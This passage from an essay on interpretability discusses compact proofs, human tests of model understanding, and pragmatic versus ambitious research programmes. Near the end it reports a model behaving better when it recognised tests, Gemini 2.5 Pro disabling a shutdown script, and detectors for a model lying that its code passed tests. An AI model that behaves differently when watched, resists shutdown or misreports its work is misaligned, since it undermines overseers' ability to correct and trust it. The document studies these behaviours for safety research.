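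The cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64 here), uses the network's division into separate paths. One path determines where the network attends, another copies, and the third is the direct path. Researchers can compute a table for each path once and look values up afterwards, which accounts for much of the reduction in proof length. They also use the fact that attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers does no more harm than the worst of them would alone. They can therefore prove that the network is right about 10, 50, 30, 20 by checking simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, they assume the worst order instead of checking each one. With these shortcuts, the proof fails to certify about 770,000 inputs that the network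 gets right.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention depends on how large a number is, and hardly at all on which number comes last. If the largest number is 50, the researchers no longer check 10 and 30 separately. They group all the numbers well below 50 and assume that the input contains whichever of them would most interfere with the correct answer. They count an input as a failure if its second-largest number is too close to the largest. This makes the proof about 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but the guarantee falls to 0.702.

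It would have fallen to 0.349 without one further trick. Suppose two parts of a network both respond to the same number $y$. When $y$ is 1, the first part adds 10 points to the right answer's lead and the second adds 0. When $y$ is 2, the first adds 0 and the second adds 10, so the total is always 10. A researcher who takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, as if $y$ could be 1 and 2 at once. If she knows that the second part depends mainly on $y$, she can add the second part's average for each value of $y$ to the first part before looking for the worst case, and she gets 10.

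The last column of the table is a direct attempt to measure how much the researchers have not understood. Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values someone would still have to measure, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. Brute force requires a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof requires only the entries in five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, which is $2^{14}$ to the nearest power of two.

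That definition assumes the proposed structure is correct. The false explanation "the network copies the first number" would leave almost nothing to fill in, so it would look like excellent understanding by this measure, and only the bound would reveal the error. The measure is also coarse. Two of the proofs leave about $2^{13}$ dimensions unexplained, although one guarantees a score of 0.702 and the other 0.283.

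### How strong the result is

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this correlation "suggestive" and conclude that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more mechanistic understanding.

There is fairly good evidence that short proofs require understanding. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they lacked a full account of how the network copies 64 numbers using only 32 dimensions. The evidence that short proofs provide understanding is weaker. One proof showed that the direct path hardly depends on the last number, because replacing its values with averages barely affected the bound. But the researchers acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

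Across all the strategies, more understanding went with worse bounds, because shorter proofs simplify the network more and so lose more detail. But among proofs of the same type, more accurate simplifications gave tighter bounds. Many of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number, and the bounds were tighter for networks in which this was closer to the truth. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of this simplification accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

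The amount of computation saved grows quickly with input length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average score of 88.4% in under two minutes. However, the task was still very easy to describe, and the networks still had only one layer.

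### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is noise. Suppose that 1,000 unexplained parts each shift the right answer's lead by 0.01, some up and some down. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. In a proof, the researcher has to allow for all 1,000 parts reducing the lead, by a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5 before these shifts, the network is almost certainly right, but she can't prove it.

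The problem gets worse when errors pass from one step of a calculation to the next. The table of attention scores is a product of several smaller tables. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well. But when they approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, their estimate of the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network's layers.

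They maintain that "challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". That is plausible for the copying mechanism but much less so for noise. A physicist understands very well why the air in a room doesn't gather in one corner, though she can't prove that it never will. A researcher who knows that a network's small errors are random and usually cancel seems to understand them in the same way, but a measure based on the worst case doesn't count this as understanding.

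The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work, shares some of this doubt. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", though it values the work as a starting point for alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments could give credit for understanding noise, but they would not be guarantees.

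### Proofs for other networks

The most informative follow-up concerns the two inconsistent explanations of one task that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss. In this task, networks are given two ways of rearranging five objects and learn to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible inputs. One team had concluded that the networks multiply tables of numbers that represent the rearrangements, and another that the networks sort the rearrangements into families (called cosets in group theory). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and that accounts for the patterns each had seen.

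To test their explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly. This network treats all inputs symmetrically, so a single run shows how far the right answer leads on every input. They then calculated the most that the real network could depart from the ideal one. Wherever the lead was larger than that, they had proved the real network right. The program can't overstate the score even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation only makes the possible departure larger.

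Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. For 45 of them the method guaranteed a score of at least 95%, and it took about 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. When they examined these failures, they found that many of the networks did not follow the explanation, so the attempted proofs had exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding.

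A proof based on the families of rearrangements guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. A useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, though a tight one is strong evidence for it. The interventions once used to support the families explanation had the opposite weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where the explanation could not be true, the results still favoured it.

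*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that does clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A block of neurons in the network turned out to approximate the area under a curve (an integral) by adding up many small pieces. Because of this, the block's error can be bounded with work that grows in proportion to the number of its weights, instead of that number multiplied by the number of inputs. The paper ties understanding to proof length more firmly than Gross and colleagues do. It describes checking every input as "zero understanding", and says that the less work a description needs, the better we have understood the block.

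None of this has yet led to comparable proofs for large language models. In a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, episode *40*), Gross still describes randomness as the biggest problem, and mentions projects that retrain networks slightly to suppress their noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly but call scaling them an open problem (Jaburi worked on the rearrangement study). In 2025 they listed as forthcoming a paper by Jaburi, Gross and two others on retraining networks to match their interpretations.

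*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies a different bottleneck: researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. It tries to build them from the features found by a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but has features that span several layers.

Another approach starts with the explanation. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, sets a network's weights so that it carries out a known algorithm, then trains it without letting the weights move further than a distance $R$ from where they started. This limits the gap between the network's performance on the training data and on new data, with a bound proportional to $R/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of training examples. This is a different kind of guarantee from a compact proof, but it is also stronger when the network stays close to something people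 can describe.

### Whether the measure is about people

Gross presented the method in *Compact Proofs* (2024), a Topos Institute talk subtitled "Measuring Quality of Understanding with a Compression-Based Metric". The length of a proof and the bound it establishes measure the quality of an explanation. They can't by themselves measure whether a person has grasped it, because they are the same whether or not anyone reads the proof.

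The measure largely ignores the part of a proof that people grasp. The insight that a mixture of distractions is no worse than the worst one belongs to the general argument, whose length Gross and colleagues leave out because it is tiny compared with the record of the computation. A computer carries out the two million operations in the sub-cubic proof. Length can still serve as a sign of understanding because a better argument usually makes the computation shorter. But an argument that takes a specialist a month to follow would score better than one that a student can follow in ten minutes if its computation took a few fewer operations.

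A machine could therefore check a short proof that nobody understands. Anyone can run the program for the rearrangement networks and get its guarantee in under a second, even without having studied the mathematics behind it. Somebody had to understand the explanation to write that program, but this could change. According to the slides from the talk, one purpose of the metric is to help build a trustworthy automated pipeline for discovering explanations. If AI systems wrote both the explanation and the proof, a regulator could have excellent grounds for trusting a network that nobody understood. On Wilkenfeld's account, the proof would be useful compression only for someone who could think with it.

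An engineer who had only the file containing the sub-cubic proof could guarantee that the network gets 70% of inputs right. A colleague who had only the sentence "it attends most to the largest number and copies it" couldn't guarantee anything, but he could predict that reordering the numbers would make little difference, and he would know where to look if the network began to output the smallest number instead. Philosophers who identify understanding with abilities would say that the colleague understands the network better. Those who require a correct explanation would probably agree, though they could use the proof as evidence that his sentence is true.

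Researchers also have to choose what to prove. They can use almost any function $f$ and probabilities $\mathcal{D}$ that they can specify formally, and Gross and colleagues chose accuracy with all inputs equally likely. If people used the network only for near ties such as 50, 49, 50, 48, the network and the explanation would stay the same, but the sub-cubic proof might guarantee almost nothing because it counts many near ties as failures.

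The loan network shows how much the choice of what to prove can matter. A regulator might want a proof that changing the entry for home ownership never changes a decision. If the network gives that entry no weight, the proof could be very short, but nobody would learn from it how the network treats debts and savings. The bank might prefer a proof that the network's decisions are accurate, but that requires a formula for who will repay a loan, and there isn't one. Picking the largest of four numbers is an unusual task because anyone can write down the right answer.

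## Testing whether people understand a model

A regulator can check a proof about a network without understanding the network, so researchers who want to know whether people understand a model have to test people. They mostly use four tests. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the output it produced, and predicts what the model will do after a particular change to the input. In error detection, she has to notice when the model is wrong. In the fourth test, researchers ask her to rate her own understanding of the model, often on a scale from 1 to 7.

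A good score on a prediction test doesn't show that an explanation helped. Anyone who knows that banks dislike debt can predict many loan decisions without one. The basic measure is therefore a difference:

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Suppose the loan officer from the earlier example answers two questions about each of ten applicants. Would the network's decision change if the applicant's debts were equal to their income? Would it change if only the home ownership entry changed? Without an explanation, she gets 12 of the 20 answers right and rates her understanding at 3 out of 7.

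She then reads the analyst's three rules, which wrongly make home ownership decisive for everyone with acceptable debts, and raises her rating to 6. Using the rules, she answers 9 of the 10 questions about debts correctly, but she is right about home ownership only for the three applicants whose debts are already too high. Her score is still 12 out of 20, so the effect is zero although her rating has doubled. The total doesn't show that she has learned something true about debts and something false about home ownership, which is a good reason to report different types of question separately.

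### Predicting what a model will do

Early experiments on forward simulation often revealed the answers. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees the explanation for the input she is tested on can read off the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and chose inputs on which the model was right only half the time, so that people couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer and assuming that the model would too.

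The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would respond to edited inputs, first without explanations of its original predictions and then with them.

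The study compared five types of explanation. LIME and three others each used a different approach:

- Anchor gives conditions under which the prediction is very likely to stay the same.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that leads to the opposite prediction.
- Prototype replaces the original network with one that classifies inputs by their resemblance to stored examples, and shows the closest example.

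Composite combined all four. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The two columns on the left and the two on the right divide up the same answers in different ways:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
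| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for income records. Only two of the 20 changes after explanations were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on income records (with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points), and Prototype raised it on edited inputs (from about 1 to 18). Even if no explanation helped, we would expect about one result in 20 to pass this threshold by luck, so the evidence for these two is not strong. Hase and Bansal point out that the intervals are wide and that some methods may have helped by an amount they couldn't measure precisely, so there isn't strong evidence that the other explanations are useless either.

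One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the model would very probably also rate similar reviews containing that word as positive. Students then had to predict how the model would rate an edited version that began "A teary film". The explanation covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave them no basis for predicting this rating. The model rated the edited version as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all five types of explanation were right.

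Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income records, students gave the highest average rating to LIME, which helped them most there. They gave the lowest to Prototype, although it had the clearest benefit for edited inputs. Hase and Bansal add that they have not shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

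### The feeling of understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the experience of thinking you understand how something works until you have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

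People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a mechanism. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the illusion of understanding is more than general overconfidence. The finding has also replicated fairly well. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

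Part of the cause may be that "understand" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a mechanism may be rating how well they can use the device. Someone who gets good results from a chatbot could easily do the same.

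The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence of understanding because overconfidence and hindsight can both produce it. After hearing an explanation, people tend to think they could have predicted the outcome. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses experiments by Keil and his co-authors to argue that scientists may be affected too. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a paper about psychology research, describes how simplistic explanations tend to make people feel they understand complex things. This is a particular concern for LIME and SHAP because both work by simplifying.

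A fall in self-ratings is also imperfect evidence. In the three preregistered studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zip works reported knowing less about how snow forms. Thinking about zips can't have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow. Perhaps trying to explain anything makes people more cautious about everything. If so, a lower rating doesn't show that a person had misjudged their understanding of that item, so researchers need an objective test as well.

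In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues used both. They asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. SHAP explanations coloured each entry red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. For one request, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

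The study had 40 participants supervised by a moderator and 107 online workers with at least an undergraduate degree. Participants explored the explanations, wrote an account of how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding after each stage, and the online workers also rated it before seeing any explanations.

| Average rating, out of 7 | Moderated | Online |
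|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online workers felt that the explanations had helped, but on average they got only 2.66 of the eight questions right. The moderated group averaged 2.85, and random guessing would have averaged 1.86. After seeing their results, 72% of the online workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, and their average rating fell below what it had been before they saw any explanations.

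This is good evidence that people can greatly overestimate how well they understand a model. It doesn't show that SHAP failed to help them, because nobody took the prediction test without explanations, and the basic measure needs that comparison. The test also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because each explanation covered a single loan request while the questions were about new ones. A participant could have understood why one borrower got a low risk score and still have had no idea how the model would treat a different borrower.

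Expertise may not protect people from this illusion. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and missed problems that the charts could have helped them find.

### Knowing the formula and missing the mistake

People may do badly with LIME or SHAP because these methods explain a model only approximately. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people the model itself, a formula that predicted the price of a New York apartment by multiplying each feature by a fixed number and adding up the results. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, some people were given a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others were given one with eight. Half of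 each group could see the numbers in the formula, and for the rest the model was a black box. Everyone saw the same predicted prices.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten practice apartments and then twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. One group had no model and only estimated prices. People who could see the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. People who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, even worse than those who saw no formula. Their description of the model was complete and accurate, but it seems to have contained too much information for them to use.

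The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for the final apartment, which had three bathrooms and one bedroom, was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants, which divided the prices by ten to make them closer to typical American ones.

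Later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the clear and black-box groups almost disappeared. Seeing the formula made people less likely to look for mistakes in the original set-up, but it doesn't seem to make them unable to recognise one.

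On ordinary apartments, the researchers found no significant difference in how closely people followed the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. They had expected people to follow the clear model more closely, which would have improved their estimates. People said they were slightly more confident in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that did not change what they did, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

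Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends preregistration and formal models for finding gaps in understanding. In the apartment study, for example, the researchers preregistered an intuitive prediction about how clear models affect people, and it turned out to be wrong. Interpretability researchers could test their own understanding in the same way, by writing down what they expect an intervention to do to a network before they try it.

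### What each test assumes

The earlier sections relied mostly on invented cases in which one standard of understanding is met and another isn't, but these experiments provide real ones. The two-feature formula made people better at predicting the model's output but worse at catching its biggest mistake. Prototype explanations may have helped people predict the effect of edits, but there is no sign that they helped people predict the model's output on new inputs. Anyone who reports that an explanation "improved understanding" therefore needs to specify the test.

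Forward simulation fits the view that understanding consists of abilities, but it tests only a modest ability. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach describe a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light knows that flipping the switch turns it on. Someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats a filament, and can apply this to other circuits. Functional understanding is enough to pass a forward simulation test. A person could also pass by using a set of rules that correctly predicts a model's loan decisions but gives the wrong reasons for them.

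Counterfactual simulation comes closest to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, which measures understanding by the ability to answer what-if questions. It also tests part of what Fleisher requires, because he explains causes through interventions. But it exposes a false reason only if the edits involve that reason. A test that changed only debts would not reveal the loan officer's mistake about home ownership.

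Error detection tests what Speith and colleagues call assessing, which takes knowledge of the world as well as of the model. Someone could know the apartment formula by heart and not realise that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom flat. That person understands the model perfectly well but doesn't know enough about apartments, or wasn't paying attention to this one.

Strevens and Khalifa hold that understanding requires a correct explanation, but testing people cannot by itself show that an explanation is correct. People who perfectly grasp a false explanation will make wrong predictions, so a low score could mean that the explanation is false or that the reader misunderstood it. Researchers can separate the two by asking people what the explanation implies and then checking those implications against the model. The apartment experiments didn't need this check because the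 explanation was the model itself. None of the accounts compared earlier treats a feeling of understanding as sufficient, so self-ratings are best used as a measure of confidence, which researchers can compare with performance.

The purpose of an explanation often decides which test to use, as with the bank's applicant and its regulator. An estate agency that wants its staff to catch bad valuations should test how well they detect errors. It would have been wrong to choose the clear formula because people could predict its valuations well.

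### Testing explanations of a model's mechanism

All three studies used small models, and none gave people features or circuits from inside a network, so their results may not apply to mechanistic explanations. Their tests may not be suitable either, because a description of a mechanism may have advantages that don't show up when people predict ordinary outputs.

The five-neuron XOR network is a simple example. Suppose that everyone in an experiment already knows that the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. One group then learns the one-sided algorithm, which uses neurons $a$ and $b$, and another learns the overlap algorithm, which uses $d$ and $e$. Everyone can predict all four outputs before and after, so the effect of both explanations is zero. A better test would ask about damage to the network:

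| Question | Correct answer | One-sided algorithm | Overlap algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for (1, 1)? | 0 | gives the answer | gives the answer |
| Does the network still work without neuron $c$? | yes | gives the answer | has no variable for $c$ |
| What happens if $e$ is stuck at 1? | the output is always 0 | has no variable for $e$ | gives the answer |

The basic measure works just as well here if the questions are about interventions inside the network. An engineer who has to repair the network would learn much more from such a test than from one about outputs. For a loan applicant, who can't change anything inside the bank's network, counterfactual questions about her own application are still better.

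Researchers can apply the same measure to a language model's account of itself. If a model's explanation for recommending against a loan is that the applicant has too much debt, people who read the explanation should be better than others at predicting what the model will recommend when the debt falls. An explanation may sound sensible and raise readers' ratings of their own understanding without improving their predictions. Barez and colleagues list models that interpret themselves as one of six research orientations, and discuss ways to validate what such models report.

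### When models write and score the explanations

Automated interpretability is another of their six orientations. A large language model can have too many features for people to study one by one, so researchers use other language models to describe them. In a common procedure, one model (the explainer) reads excerpts of text that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model (the judge) reads the description and new excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. The description's score depends on how well these predictions match the recorded activations. In a more detailed version, the judge estimates the activation on every word, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values.

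This is forward simulation with a model in place of the person, and a badly designed test can mislead in the same way. For example, a feature might respond only to the word "blue", while the explainer describes it as "words for colours". If the judge is given five excerpts that contain "blue" and five that mention no colours, such as football results, it sorts all ten correctly and the description gets a perfect score. If the other five excerpts had mentioned red or yellow things instead, the judge would have predicted that all ten activate the feature and got only five right, which is no better than guessing. Researchers should also measure how well the judge does without the description, as Hase and Bansal did with people.

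Even a well-designed test of this kind measures only how much a description helps the judge. If the explainer and the judge are copies of the same model, a vague phrase might trigger the right associations in both but puzzle human readers. A specialist may also easily understand a technical description that the judge can't use. Researchers can check for such differences by giving people a sample of the same descriptions and excerpts. If the descriptions that help the judge most also tend to help people most, the judge is a reasonable substitute for testing people on the rest. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for a new judge or a very different kind of feature.

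A judge with a high score can predict when a feature will be active, which is one of the abilities on Speith and colleagues' list. Even if that counts as understanding, the judge is a model, so it doesn't follow that any person understands the network. With automated descriptions, it is quite possible that nobody does. Reading a million descriptions at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, and a person who finished would still need to know how the features interact.

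Researchers will presumably look up descriptions when they need them instead, which is sensible but risky. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that easier access will strengthen this illusion. A searchable list of described features, each with a high score, seems likely to encourage it. Barez and colleagues list "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A researcher with such a list can test her understanding by choosing a few features, predicting what the network will do when she changes them, and comparing her accuracy with that of a colleague who doesn't have the list.

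## Replacing understanding with success at a task

A researcher who uses her list of features to predict the effects of an intervention better than her colleague does has shown that the list is useful. She could stop there, without asking whether she understands the network. People often want an explanation of an AI model for a practical purpose, such as finding faults, predicting failures or changing its behaviour. Perhaps researchers should measure success at those tasks and drop understanding as a goal.

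Maya Krishnan made the philosophical case for this in 2020. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her argument that interpretability is a means to other ends. She thinks the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that treating a lack of interpretability as the problem makes people overlook solutions that don't involve interpretation. If a regulator suspects that a bank's network discriminates by age, she can compare its decisions about older and younger applicants with similar finances. If the older applicants do worse, the bank has something to fix, however the network works internally. People already judge whether a human loan officer is fair without examining her brain.

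Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that scientists who use no AI also have to accept some uncertainty about their conclusions, so demanding full transparency from an AI system before trusting it may be asking too much. Buijsman, in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses four papers that argue that neither trust nor other goals require explanations, and finds that these papers leave room for disagreement.

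Krishnan's argument works well when people can check without an explanation whether the end has been met, as the regulator can. It works less well for Ben, whom the bank turned down. If Fleisher is right that the bank owes applicants the true reason for their treatment, giving Ben that reason is one of the ends, and no statistic about the bank's other decisions can replace it.

### From a distant goal to a proxy task

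In late 2025 a team at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a research programme. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Wiblin, introducing an interview with team member Neel Nanda, reports that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

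A focused project now begins with an account of how the work could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well. The researchers then choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal such as detecting deception in future AI systems. They can't study future systems, so they also choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. For deception, the task might be to catch a model that lies about having faked the tests of its code. The researchers should choose a different task if success at this one wouldn't convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

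They then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), steering, and training a probe (a simple classifier used to detect a property in the model's activations). They develop a more complicated method only if these fail, and then compare it with the simpler ones.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a probe detects a coding model's lies better than a baseline, a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought. The team collects 200 of the coding model's reports, half of which falsely claim that the code passed its tests. A detector that flags everything would catch every lie, so the team adjusts both detectors to wrongly flag 5 of the 100 honest reports, then compares how many lies each one catches. It also repeats the test on lies of a different kind.

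| Detector | Lies about tests caught, out of 100 | Other lies caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model reading the chain of thought | 80 | 35 |
| Probe | 83 | 70 |

The probe's lead of 3 on the original task could easily be luck and would hardly justify the extra work, but its lead of 35 on the other lies is a good reason to use it. The baseline might have done so badly there because it was mostly catching admissions, which the model happened to write down when it lied about tests. Google DeepMind warns that researchers who try too hard to raise a score on a proxy task can end up with this kind of detector, which exploits the quirks of the task and is useless for the real problem.

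Success means something slightly different when a project makes a claim about how a model works, because the researchers then have to derive a prediction from the claim and test it. The prediction can't be trivial or stated purely in interpretability's own terms. Finding a feature that affects the model and seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence. Researchers have better evidence if steering the model with a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often it resorts to blackmail. Google DeepMind also wants to judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by their results on tasks.

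### What the simple methods achieved

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Researchers made a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%.

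The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simple vector, although the field had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the case to argue that objective tasks should guide interpretability research.

Google DeepMind studied why its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, without looking inside the model. The model was solving a series of maths problems. It had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that it could finish. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added to the prompt that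 shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on other tasks. The team expected a classifier built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that are active when the text names a person or place the model can recall facts about. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools have also given AI agents that investigate other models no clear advantage over agents that only test behaviour.

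These results support the pragmatic view fairly strongly for problems that researchers have already identified. But comparing methods on known problems favours methods that need a known problem to work on, so it may undervalue methods that find new problems.

### The case for complete understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of understanding networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gives two main reasons. The first is that it can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which of several hypotheses about it is right, especially if the model may be scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by adding lines that print a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer see at once that several of her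 assumptions were wrong.

His second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a fix to a program works has a better idea of which changes would undo it than someone who switched settings until the program worked.

Gao also thinks he can measure his programme's progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with an ordinary model isn't entirely fair. He also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of.

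One reader replied that full understanding is impossible because nobody could hold all the detail of an AI system in their head. Gao might answer that a person only needs to look up the details relevant to a particular question. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it, which requires the rest of the details. If Gao settles for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, the reader sees little reason to call the programme ambitious. I think this is a good objection to complete understanding as a goal, but it doesn't affect Gao's point that knowing more about why a fix works helps to predict when it will fail.

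Another worry is that the pragmatic programme may select against understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if interpretability methods are kept only when they beat baselines that need fewer resources, the methods kept will be good at raising a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand a model. Discoveries can also become useful in ways nobody planned. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* reports that discovering the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern led to better designs for other kinds of language model. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and says its own team disagrees about how many. It expects too many to do so anyway, because they enjoy it.

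Barez and colleagues compare the two programmes, along with four others:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | immediate safety interventions | complete causal understanding |
| Measure of success | performance on proxy tasks | faithfulness, and whether people can simulate the model from the explanation |
| Expected time to impact | short | long |
| Ability to scale | high | low |
| Robustness to deception by the model | medium | high |

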